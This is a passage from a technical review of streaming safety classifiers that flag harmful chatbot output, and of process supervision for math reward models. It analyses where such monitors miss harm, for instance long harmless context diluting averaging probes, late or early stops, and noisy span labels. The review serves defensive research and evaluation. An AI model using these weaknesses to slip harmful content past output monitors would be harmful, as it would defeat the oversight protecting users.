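Attention helps, but enough harmless tokens can still outweigh a harmful request. Suppose an attention probe has learned to give each harmful token about 3,000 times the weight of a harmless one. In the short prompt, the request gets 99.7% of the total weight. In the long prompt, it gets only 25%, because the tiny weights of the many harmless tokens add up.

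MultiMax, the new design, takes maxima instead:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ).

Here yⱼ is a list of features that a small network computes at token j, and each vₕ is a learned "head" that turns those features into a score. The probe takes each head's highest score across all tokens and adds these maximums together. Adding harmless code can't lower a head's maximum, but it creates more chances for a token to get a misleadingly high score.

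A compromise, the max of rolling means, takes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and then uses the highest of these averages. Like Anthropic's 16-token average, it requires evidence from several neighboring tokens. The table gives the results on long prompts:

| Probe | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
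| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Max of rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The two averaging probes missed nearly everything. This may be partly because Kramár and colleagues chose the probes' thresholds using short prompts. The last row shows that attention can work on long prompts if the training data include them, but including them made training 22 times as expensive.

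MultiMax missed almost nothing, but it flagged too many harmless prompts. On a measure that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, its error was 5.35%, compared with 3.53% for the attention probe trained on short prompts. The max of rolling means had an error of 2.64%, and the researchers chose it for their further experiments. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also produced probes that take maxima over tokens, which suggests that the idea doesn't just reflect one team's preferences.

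A developer can trace each maximum back to a token, as with the network of Fujikawa and Sato. Kramár and colleagues had placed the harmful requests themselves, so they could have checked whether those tokens fell within the requests. They report only whether the probe flagged the prompt, and they note that they didn't study flagging a response partway through.

Still, their results are indirect evidence about where the high scores occur. The max of rolling means flagged 97% of the harmful long prompts and about 1% of the harmless ones, which consisted of similar code. The high scores must therefore usually come from the harmful request or from text after it, where the activations can still carry information about the request. This narrows the location a lot when the request is at the end of the prompt, but very little when it is at the beginning.

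### Choosing features with response labels

*NExT-Guard* trains no new classifier. It argues that a classifier built to judge complete responses must already accumulate evidence of harm as it processes the text, so a monitor only has to find that evidence in the classifier's activations. In the main tests, the monitor reads the activations of Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a safety classifier for complete texts.

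The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the activations at each token into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Individual features often correspond to recognizable concepts, such as violence or a particular kind of crime. The autoencoder learns these features by reconstructing the activations, without using safety labels.

Response labels come in when NExT-Guard chooses which features to watch. For each feature, it takes the highest value anywhere in a response, then compares these maxima between harmful and harmless responses:

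sⱼ = (mean in harmful − mean in harmless) / (standard deviation in harmful + standard deviation in harmless).

A feature scores well if it is consistently higher in harmful responses. NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 highest-scoring features. While a chatbot writes, the monitor multiplies each chosen feature's value at the current token by sⱼ, adds the results, and stops the response if the total passes a threshold. Because the total uses feature values from only the current token, it can serve directly as that token's harm score, whereas MultiMax adds up maxima from different tokens.

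*NExT-Guard* also chooses its features using labels on whole responses, so it can choose the wrong ones. Suppose a feature for dangerous doses has a mean maximum of 4 in harmful answers and 1 in harmless ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Its score is 2. A feature for enthusiastic greetings might have a mean maximum of 5 in harmful answers, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and always be zero in harmless ones. Its score is 10, so the monitor would give the greeting feature five times the weight of the dose feature. *NExT-Guard* assumes that irrelevant content averages out over enough examples, but these greetings would not, because they appear only in harmful answers.

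On three sets of labeled responses, NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 84.3%, compared with 77.0% for the best competing streaming monitor, Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream. Almost the entire advantage comes from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8% and Qwen3Guard scored 63.7%. On Aegis2.0 they scored 82.9% and 82.7%, and on BeaverTails NExT-Guard scored lower, with 81.2% against 84.6%. Because NExT-Guard selects its features using public safety datasets, it may have adapted to SafeRLHF's standard for what counts as harmful.

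These scores measure only whether the monitor flagged a response at some point. But *NExT-Guard* also includes a test of where the monitor stopped.

### Testing where a monitor stops

A streaming monitor can stop a harmful response too late, after the user has read the dangerous part, or too early, while the text is still harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) checked an earlier Anthropic system for late stops. The system, which had one classifier for prompts and another for outputs, blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons.

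When only the output classifier flagged a response, the researchers cut it off at the token where the classifier's score first passed the threshold. They then used a language model to check whether the text before the cut was already harmful, comparing it with an answer from a model without safeguards. The language model classified 117 of the shortened responses as harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

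The percentage makes late stops look rarer than they may have been. Many of the 10,000 attempts could not have produced one, because the prompt classifier had flagged them too. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many responses the output classifier stopped alone. If it stopped 2,000 alone, nearly 6% of those stops came too late. The test also can't detect early stops, so a classifier that ended every response at its first word would have received the best possible score, 0%.

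The timing study in *NExT-Guard* can detect both errors because it compares each monitor with the human-marked onsets in its 300 responses. The researchers recorded where each monitor first triggered, as a fraction of the response's length, and plotted the distribution of these positions next to that of the onsets. NExT-Guard's distribution had a similar shape to the human one and peaked in about the same place. The two monitors trained on token labels triggered near the beginning much more often.

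This is the most direct evidence for any of these monitors that labels on whole responses can be enough to find where harm begins. But it has a serious gap, because two distributions can match even when the individual stops are wrong. Suppose harm begins 20% of the way through one response and 80% of the way through another. A monitor that stopped the first at 80% and the second at 20% would reproduce the human distribution exactly and be wrong both times. The average distance between each stop and the onset of harm in the same response would have been more informative, but *NExT-Guard* doesn't report it.

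Some of the difference in timing may also come from the monitors' thresholds. Lowering a monitor's threshold can only make it stop earlier or at the same token. NExT-Guard's threshold was adjustable, while the competing monitors ran with their default settings. A fairer comparison would first adjust all the monitors to flag the same share of harmless responses.

The harm in these 300 responses was also easy to locate, which favored the monitors. Harm that builds up over several paragraphs would be harder for both annotators and monitors to locate. SingProbe's developers have since built SingStreamBench, a benchmark that measures whether a monitor avoids flagging a harmless beginning and promptly flags harm once it appears.

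## Span labels produced by models and rules

In multiple instance learning, the classifier must infer which parts of a response are harmful. A developer can instead have another model or a rule label the parts, then train a classifier on these pseudo-labels as if people had written them. Pseudo-labels can identify the harmful part when response-level labels are not enough to do so. For example, a language model that has learned the safe limit for paracetamol can mark the dangerous dose and leave "Great question!" unmarked. But the classifier also learns that model's mistakes and its criteria for what counts as the harmful part.

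### Three ways to label FineHarm

The main example is FineHarm, a dataset that Li and colleagues built from responses that already had whole-response labels, mostly from a public safety dataset called WildGuard. They added harmful responses from an uncensored Llama model and labeled these by majority vote of three automatic moderation services. They then tried three ways of finding the harmful words.

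The first method compares a safety-trained model with its uncensored counterpart. Each model computes the probability of every token in the harmful response, given the text before it. The method labels a token harmful if the two probabilities differ by at least 0.5, on the theory that safety training makes harmful words less likely. It therefore misses any harmful word to which both models give a probability below 0.5. Even an uncensored model might give "four" a probability of only 0.3 after "The right dose for an adult is", because many other numbers could come next.

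In the second method, GPT-4o-mini deletes as few words as possible to make the response harmless, and the words it deletes count as harmful. This comes close to measuring contribution. However, the worked examples in the model's instructions delete harmless words as well as harmful ones. They delete "fraud" from "insurance fraud", but also "request" from a polite refusal and "regardless of" from a sentence about respecting people regardless of their beliefs.

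Li and colleagues checked the results of both methods by hand and found neither reliable enough. In the third method, a language model splits each response into sentences and labels every sentence harmful or harmless. The researchers discard any response whose sentence labels contradict its overall label. A grammar rule then marks the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful.

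To compare the methods, Li and colleagues trained a monitor with 1.5 billion parameters on each set of labels. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses, was 89.9% with the probability gaps, 92.8% with the deletions and 97.9% with the grammar rule. These scores measure only whether the monitor classified whole responses correctly, which even the greeting scorer could do. They are good evidence about which labels train the best response classifier, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how well any of the labels match words that people marked.

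### What the percentages measure

In harmful responses to harmful prompts, FineHarm labels 46.0% of sentences and 32.8% of words as harmful. The word figure is lower because the grammar rule marks only some of the words in harmful sentences, so the difference is not evidence that harm is more concentrated. If harmful and harmless sentences are equally long on average, the rule marked about 71% (32.8/46.0) of the words in harmful sentences. With the same sentences judged harmful, marking every word in them would have given 46%, and marking only nouns would have given much less than 32.8%.

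The rule can also miss the words that make a sentence harmful. In "The right dose for an adult is four tablets every two hours", it would mark "right", "dose", "adult", "tablets" and "hours". Software that identifies parts of speech often puts numbers in a separate class, in which case the rule would count "four" and "two" as harmless. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not capture all the nuances of harmful content.

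The sentence labels also have problems. The instructions ask the language model to mark sentences that are "harmful or sensitive", so a harmless sentence on a sensitive subject can get a harmful label. The template includes only the response, so the model judges an answer like "Yes, that's safe" without knowing the question. One example in the instructions marks a sentence that announces detailed steps for hurting a public figure but contains none of them, so its label is more a prediction of harm than a judgment of the sentence itself.

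The number of discarded responses suggests how often the sentence labels were wrong. Li and colleagues started with 29,564 harmless responses and kept 16,245. If the consistency check removed all the others, the language model marked at least one sentence as harmful in 45% of the harmless responses. By the same reasoning, it marked no sentences as harmful in just 9% of the harmful responses. Some of the original response labels may have been wrong, but the imbalance suggests that the model tends to label too many sentences as harmful.

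Discarding these responses makes the two levels of labels agree, but it also removes many harmless answers that look harmful, which a classifier needs in order to learn which wording is harmless. The test set comes from the same filtered data, so a monitor's score on FineHarm doesn't show how it would handle such answers.

### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues trained their Streaming Content Monitor on these labels. It consists of a language model from the Qwen2.5 family with two small classifiers attached. One gives every token a score, and the other reads the last token's activations and gives the whole response a score, c_hol. Training minimizes

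L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_hol + β · L_logic.

L_tok compares the token scores with the pseudo-labels, L_hol compares c_hol with the label of the response, and α and β set the weights. The third term uses max pooling to connect the two classifiers. If c_tok is the highest token score in the response, then

L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol · c_tok).

The expression in brackets is the probability that the statement "if the response is harmful, at least one token is harmful" holds, treating the two scores as independent probabilities. The statement fails only if the response is harmful and no token is, which has probability c_hol(1 − c_tok). Three cases show how the term behaves:

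| Response score c_hol | Highest token score c_tok | Expression in brackets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.046 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.280 | 1.273 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

The loss is high in the second case, where the response looks harmful but no token does, and almost zero in the third, where a token looks harmful but the response seems harmless. Li and colleagues also want every token in a harmless response to count as harmless, but only the token loss, not this formula, enforces that.

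Training with the logical term gave better results at all three model sizes:

| Parameters | Macro F1 with the term | Macro F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.64% | 94.78% |
| 1.5 billion | 97.91% | 92.53% |
| 7 billion | 97.45% | 96.13% |

For the smallest and largest models, the term mostly helped the monitor catch more harmful responses. The largest model's recall rose from 92.4% to 97.2%, but false alarms also increased. Both changes are expected, because the term can raise token scores but never directly lower them. A high score on any token satisfies the term, so it can't improve localization by itself.

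Li and colleagues also found that the monitor did relatively poorly with α = 0, which removes the token loss, and they conclude that relying only on response-level information leads to frequent false alarms. The same asymmetry complicates this conclusion. Without the token loss, the token classifier learns only from the logical term, so nothing directly trains it to give harmless tokens low scores. A fairer test of response-level labels would use a loss that also lowers the token scores in harmless responses, as ordinary multiple instance learning does.

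### Localization or early recognition?

In use, the monitor stops a response after a set number of tokens, four in the main tests, have scored above a threshold. On average, it needed only 18% of a response's tokens. It caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

We can't tell whether these stops were well placed without knowing where the harm began. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 21 sentences, nearly half of which are labeled harmful, and the harmful words are spread roughly evenly through each response. If each sentence independently had a 46% chance of being harmful, the first harmful sentence would be about the second, on average. A stop 18% of the way through comes around the fourth sentence, so it could easily be late. But harmful sentences probably cluster, and a response that opens with a long disclaimer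 may still be harmless at that point. Li and colleagues had a label for every word and could have compared each stop with the first harmful word in the same response, but they report only where the stops fell and how well the monitor classified whole responses.

The monitor could have recognized many harmful responses without finding any harmful words, because it also reads the prompt. All but 160 of FineHarm's 12,837 harmful responses answer harmful prompts. A rule that labeled every response to a harmful prompt as harmful would have a macro F1 of 78% on the full dataset. Most of its errors would be the 6,091 harmless responses to such prompts. Many of those are presumably refusals, which a monitor can recognize from their first few words.

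Li and colleagues want the monitor to predict harm before it appears. They call each token's score its contribution to the harm, but they also use it as the probability that the whole response is harmful, including the text still to come. They praise the monitor for attending to "However" in a response that condemns poaching and then explains how to do it. The word helps predict the harmful text that follows, but it isn't harmful itself, and the grammar rule would never mark it.

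Monitors trained only on whole-response labels can recognize harmful responses early. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) trained five classifiers on prompts paired with complete responses, with one label per pair, then tested them on unfinished responses. They measured AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds and suits data in which harm is rare. Given the first 30% of a response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-response AUPRC. For four of the five, most of the improvement over the prompt alone came within the first 10% of the response. The paper illustrates why with two answers to a question about getting into a neighbor's Wi-Fi. One begins "I can't help" and the other begins "Sure!", so the first words are enough to tell them apart.

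*SingProbe Technical Report* raises the same concern about FineHarm, reporting "substantial noise" in the fine-grained labels after a manual inspection. It also observes that most harmful responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start, so a monitor can score well by reacting to the question or to early wording. The report's benchmark, SingStreamBench, makes it harder to score well this way. Its 210 hand-checked examples include safe refusals of harmful questions, harmless beginnings with harmless continuations, and answers to several questions of which only one is harmful.

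They compared monitors on both benchmarks by AUROC on individual tokens:

| Monitor | FineHarm | SingStreamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on copied response labels | 0.947 | 0.918 |
| SingProbe | 0.955 | 0.960 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters, strict setting | 0.955 | 0.868 |

The two probes used the same training data and underlying model, so the comparison is fair. They score almost the same on FineHarm, even though one was trained on labels that mark every token of a harmful response as harmful. On SingStreamBench the gap is five times as large. A high score on FineHarm is therefore weak evidence that a probe can locate the harmful parts of a response. Qwen3Guard-Stream's lower score is harder to interpret, because that model was trained on different data and SingProbe's developers designed the benchmark.

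The Streaming Content Monitor's 18% result is good evidence that it recognizes harmful conversations early. It may also locate the harm, but these experiments don't show that it does.

### ShieldHead: correcting copied labels

A developer can also start with copied labels and correct them during training. Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this in *ShieldHead* with a probe that reads the last layer of a chatbot's activations. They call the process label disambiguation and describe it as a form of multiple instance learning, but it gives each token its own label.

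The method keeps two prototypes, which are averages of the activations at tokens the probe confidently considers safe or unsafe. If P is the matrix of prototypes and h the activations at a token, the similarity scores are s = softmax(P · h). The token's label Y then changes to

σY + (1 − σ)s,

where σ falls from 0.98 to 0.5 during training. For the first 2,000 steps only the prototypes change, which gives the probe time to become more reliable.

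Suppose "See a doctor" starts with an unsafe label of 1 because it comes from the dangerous answer, and its activations have an unsafe similarity of 0.2. With σ = 0.5, its label falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Xuan and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, so each token's label seems to have changed only once. In that case, no token in a harmful response could get an unsafe label below 0.5, however closely it resembled safe text.

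No outside judge supplies these labels, so they depend on the probe's existing predictions. If the probe confidently flags "Great question!" as unsafe, that greeting helps form the unsafe prototype, and similar greetings keep their unsafe labels.

Correcting the token labels improved the classification of whole responses. The average F1 was 81.7% with response labels and corrected token labels, 80.0% without the token labels, and 79.7% with copied token labels that were never corrected.

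To test localization, two annotators labeled all 2,694 tokens in 30 prompts and their responses. ShieldHead reached an F1 of 84.7% and an accuracy of 78.0%. Because 65% of the tokens were unsafe, marking every token as unsafe would already give an F1 of 78.6%. GPT-4, which Xuan and colleagues tested on words instead of tokens, scored 73.6%.

The annotators also marked every token after the first unsafe one as unsafe, so this test rewards finding where the harm starts. The corrections during training, however, are meant to lower the scores of harmless tokens even when they come after the harm. A probe that correctly learned to give "See a doctor" a low score after harmful text would lose points on this test.

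### Qwen3Guard-Stream: two checks for the onset

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a procedure for finding the onset directly. For each beginning of a harmful response, several language models write continuations. The beginning passes the first check if the classifier Qwen3Guard-Gen rates at least 85% of the completed responses unsafe or controversial. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, then judges the beginning alone, with instructions not to predict what comes next. The onset is the last token of the shortest beginning that passes both checks, and it and all later tokens get the label of the whole response.

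The first check measures future risk, and the second checks whether the text so far is harmful. Qwen3Guard's developers added the second because a harmless beginning can still lead to mostly harmful continuations. In principle, the second check usually determines the label, because once a text contains a dangerous dose, nearly every continuation results in a harmful response unless the chatbot takes the advice back. The continuations are useful mainly when the judge wrongly flags a harmless beginning.

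But the two checks are not independent, because Qwen3Guard-Gen was trained on labels chosen by a vote of several Qwen models, including the same Qwen3-235B-A22B. The vote matched human labels with an F1 above 90%, but any error the models share could pass both checks. The safety policy also limits what the labels can capture. It has eight categories for responses, including violence, illegal acts and copyright violation, but none for mistaken medical advice. The nearest covers self-harm and dangerous activities, so the paracetamol answer might never be labelled harmful.

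The evidence on localization is better for Qwen3Guard-Stream than for FineHarm. Human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 responses, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's first alarm fell in that sentence in nearly 86% of them. The developers had annotators mark sentences because people agree poorly about individual tokens. They also dropped responses on which the annotators disagreed, so the result applies to responses where the onset was fairly clear. We also don't know how often the marked sentence was the first in the response, in which case a monitor that always stopped immediately would succeed too.

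*NExT-Guard* found that the same monitor tended to stop too early. Both results can be true because an alarm on the first word of the right sentence counts as correct in one test and early in the other. When responses included the chatbot's reasoning before its answer, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases.

### SentGuard: labels for unfinished responses

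*SentGuard* trains its monitor on about 56,000 full and partial conversations from the StreamSafe dataset. Each harmful response is annotated with the earliest sentence that contains evidence of harm. Partial responses that end before that sentence are labeled safe, and those that include it are labeled unsafe. The researchers take extra examples from just before and just after that sentence.

Their "sentences" are often parts of sentences, because the software cuts the text at every comma as well as every full stop. It also cuts at decimal points, so "Take 1.5 grams" becomes "Take 1." and "5 grams". The researchers checked a subset of the labels by hand. They also required that once part of a response is unsafe, every longer part stays unsafe, so a response cannot become safe again by correcting itself.

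If every judge correctly identified the paracetamol dose as the harm, the procedures would still label the answer differently:

| Procedure | "The right dose for an adult is" | "four tablets every two hours" | "See a doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineHarm | nouns and adjectives harmful | nouns harmful, numbers possibly not | harmless |
| ShieldHead | starts harmful, may weaken | starts harmful | starts harmful, may weaken |
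| Qwen3Guard-Stream | harmless | harmful from "hours" | harmful |
| SentGuard | no label until the sentence ends | text so far harmful at the end | text so far harmful |

A monitor that learned Qwen3Guard-Stream's or SentGuard's labels perfectly could show a service when to stop a response, but deleting every flagged sentence would also remove the advice to see a doctor. FineHarm's labels avoid this mistake, but they would teach a monitor to flag the word "dose" before any number appears. If developers use a monitor's scores to train a chatbot, as Li and colleagues did in a preference-training experiment, these errors carry over to the chatbot.

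Across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful responses within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless ones. The first figure counts an alarm in a harmful response as a success even if it came before the harm, so, like the Streaming Content Monitor's 18%, it measures how early the monitor raises an alarm but not whether the alarm is in the right place.

Adding labels on partial responses to the labels on full responses made the monitor react earlier. On WildGuard's test set, the share of harmful responses it caught within two sentences rose from 61.3% to 88.7%. The researchers argue that a lower threshold doesn't fully explain this, because the gains persist later in the response. But a lower threshold would also catch at least as many responses at every later point. To rule it out, they would have to compare false alarms with and without the added labels,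 and this experiment doesn't include that comparison.

A classifier that perfectly reproduced a judge's labels would also reproduce the judge's standard for what counts as harmful. Mishra and colleagues had two people label 1,050 responses, and the first marked 161 as harmful while the second marked 103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which labeled the full dataset of nearly 42,000 responses, marked 163 of the same responses as harmful. It agreed more closely with the first person than the two people agreed with each other, so a classifier trained on its labels will mostly learn the first person's standard.

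## Process supervision and the future risk of an unfinished response

Researchers who train models to solve mathematics problems also have to choose between judging whole responses and judging their parts. With outcome supervision, a model learns only from whether its final answer is right, while with process supervision it learns from a judgment of every step. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the second method as rewarding each correct step of reasoning. Mathematics is convenient for comparing the two because software can check the final answer and a person can check the steps.

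### Grading steps in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. For one reward model, they labeled every step by whether the final answer was correct. For the other, annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. The steps before it were labeled "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect". Each label therefore shows whether the solution so far contains a major mistake. The first such mistake divides a solution in two, as the onset of harm divides a response.

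The reward model trained on copied labels matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but matched labels of the kind it was trained on only 77% of the time. Part of the reason may be that a model reading a correct first step can't predict that the solution will go wrong later. But the results were similar for the last step alone, so this can't be the full explanation. Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking the steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold in other subjects, because in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

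A model rewarded only for correct final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human solutions. But 19.8% of the first model's correct answers contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These rates are rough because raters often disagreed about the steps.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. Its process-supervised reward model chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, all written by a model built from GPT-4. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, a leading result at the time. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-supervised model.

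Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. This is noisy-or pooling with "wrong" in place of "harmful", because a solution is wrong if at least one step is wrong. Multiplying worked better than taking the lowest step score, which corresponds to max pooling.

The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so comparing them was not entirely fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, labeled by the large process-supervised model. Process supervision gave better results at every amount of data. They explain that most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, so learning that one more is wrong adds much less information than learning, for example, that its first six steps are right and the seventh is wrong.

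### What step labels cost

Good step labels take a lot of work. Lightman and colleagues collected nearly 1.1 million labels to get their final 800,000, and admitted only annotators who matched the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of the screening questions. Uesato and colleagues threw out about a fifth of their data because annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, note that solutions in two standard test sets average 7 and 13 steps, so each solution needs many labels. They add that the definition of a step often has to change with the subject, since a step in a proof differs greatly from a step in running a program.

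Choosing the right solutions to label saves some of this work. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed annotators wrong solutions that their current reward model had rated highly, and a smaller experiment suggested that this makes each label about 2.6 times as useful. A safety team could similarly prioritize labeling harmful responses that its monitor scores as harmless.

Annotators also stopped at the first mistake. That saves time, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the further reason that correctness can become ambiguous afterward. If one step wrongly finds that x is 5 and the next doubles it to 10, the second step's arithmetic is correct but its result is wrong. If a harmful response gives two dangerous doses, however, stopping at the first leaves the second unlabeled, and a service that edits responses would need to find both.

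### Finishing the response many times

A developer can also estimate the quality of a step without asking anyone about it. A model finishes the solution several times from that step, and software checks where the attempts end up. This is called Monte Carlo estimation, a general name for estimating an average from random samples. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives two ways to turn K continuations into a label:

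soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / K

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

The same method works for harm if a judge checks each completed response. Suppose a chatbot finishes the paracetamol answer eight times, starting after the third sentence, and one response is harmful. It then does the same starting after the fourth sentence, which gives the dangerous dose. Seven of these responses are harmful, and in the eighth the chatbot takes back the dose.

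| Labeling rule | Before the dose (1 of 8 harmful) | After the dose (7 of 8 harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Harmful if any continuation is harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Safe if any continuation is safe | safe | safe |

The average rises by 0.75 at the fourth sentence, while the results of both all-or-nothing rules stay the same. The last row corresponds to the hard label in mathematics, which marks a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds. Qwen3Guard's rule of at least 85% harmful continuations would work here, since seven of the eight (87.5%) are harmful, but it would have failed if a second continuation had corrected the dose.

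Eight samples give only a rough estimate, which can't take any value between 0 and 0.125. If the true risk before the dose is 0.04, as in the earlier table, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the eight continuations is harmful, which would make the estimate at least 0.125.

A monitor can use the average to judge whether a response is likely to end up harmful, and an editor can use the change in the average to find the sentences responsible. After "See a doctor", the average would stay near 0.875 because the response is still likely to end up harmful, but the change would be close to zero because this sentence isn't the problem.

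Sampling takes a lot of compute. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations if each step gets eight. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a shortcut that tests a step in the middle, then repeats this in the half that must contain the first mistake. With ten steps, this takes at most four tests, or 32 continuations. The shortcut assumes that the chance of success stays low after a mistake, so it would be unreliable for a model that often corrects itself.

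A deeper problem is that the labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. *SCAN* (2025) explains that they measure how likely this model is to reach the right answer, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A weak model may fail after a correct step, and a strong one may recover from a mistake. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) therefore separates process reward models, which judge the current step, from value models, which predict eventual success. A model trained on sampled labels is a value model in this sense, even if its developers call it a process reward model.

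This difference seems to matter for finding mistakes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step of a solution or recognize that there is none. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an F1 of 28.9% when trained on sampled labels and 56.5% when trained on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, although the two sets of training data also differed in other ways.

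### Step rewards without step labels

Yuan and colleagues get rewards for steps without sampling or labeling any. They define the reward for a whole response y as

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β is a constant. DPO uses the same quantity. They train π on labels for whole solutions, which raises r for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. Because log-probabilities add up over the tokens, the reward splits into one term per token:

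r(y) = Σ β log [π(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π_ref(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁)].

The implicit process reward of a step is the sum of the terms for its tokens. Suppose the frozen copy gives "four" a probability of 0.02 after "The right dose for an adult is", and the trained model gives it 0.002. With β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, "four" gets a reward of 0.05 × log 0.1 = −0.115. A token that has the same probability under both models gets a reward of zero.

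Yuan and colleagues also prove that the running total of these terms, qₜ, is a kind of forecast. The proof starts from e^(r(y)/β), which equals π(y)/π_ref(y), and averages it over all the ways in which π_ref might finish the text y₁…yₜ. The ratio for the text so far is the same for every continuation, so it comes out of the average. What remains is

Σ π_ref(rest) · π(rest)/π_ref(rest) = Σ π(rest) = 1,

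because the probabilities of all continuations add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

qₜ = β log E[e^(r(y)/β) | y₁…yₜ].

For a fixed reward function, this is close to the average reward over continuations when β is large and close to the highest reward when β is near zero. It therefore lies between the soft and hard versions of sampling, but doesn't require any sampling.

However, the proof doesn't use the labels, so it holds for any two language models, even if neither has learned anything about correctness or harm. qₜ therefore correctly forecasts the reward that π gives to complete responses, but nothing guarantees that π penalizes the right tokens. If every rejected answer opens with "Great question!", training can lower the reward of those answers by penalizing the greeting instead of the dose.

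The first tests measured only how well the method chose among solutions. After training on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, the DPO version picked a correct solution 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for Math-Shepherd, a well-known sampling method that Yuan and colleagues reimplemented. Another version, trained with a cross-entropy loss, reached 48.4%. Math-Shepherd needed almost 39 times as much computation. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve the implicit rewards, but Yuan and colleagues caution that those labels were noisy and better ones might help.

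A model can choose good solutions without finding the mistakes in bad ones. Fan and colleagues applied the method to a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, training it on 197,000 solutions. When choosing among eight solutions, the trained model was correct 68.8% of the time, compared with 67.8% for a majority vote. On ProcessBench it scored 41.5%, while the same model without this training scored 63.8% when asked to check the steps.

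### TIPS: rewarding only the final verdict

In Fan and colleagues' own method, TIPS, the model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step, and finally predicts whether the solution is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if this prediction is right and 0 if wrong. Reinforcement learning then makes everything in the successful attempts more likely, including the step labels, which nobody has checked. The model should predict correctly more often when it examines the steps carefully, so training should favor careful checking.

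| Method | Solutions used in training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit process rewards, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 197,000 | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted only | none | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | 3,200 | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted only | none | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 | 85.2% |

The best version beat GPT-5.4-Instruct, a much larger OpenAI model, which scored 79.4% without special training. This is strong evidence that labels on whole responses can improve localization. The result is consistent with the greeting example, where such labels could not identify the harmful part, because TIPS starts with a model that already knows a lot about mathematics and only has to be trained to use that knowledge. When Fan and colleagues had the model give its labels without writing out its reasoning, training raised its step score by 0.7 points instead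 of 13.9.

They also offer a theorem about how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R).

D is the true outcome, Y the true step labels, R the model's internal representation before it starts to reason, and Pₑ the model's error rate in predicting the outcome. The first term is the model's initial uncertainty about the outcome. The second, H_b(Pₑ), grows with the error rate, up to a rate of one half. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if all the step labels were known. The guarantee is strongest when the outcome is hard to guess at first, the model predicts it well, and the step labels determine it.

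But the outcome is either yes or no, so the bound can't exceed one bit, and identifying one of ten equally likely steps takes about 3.3 bits. Reasoning that only established that the solution is wrong could satisfy the theorem without locating the mistake. The evidence for TIPS therefore has to come from its ProcessBench scores.

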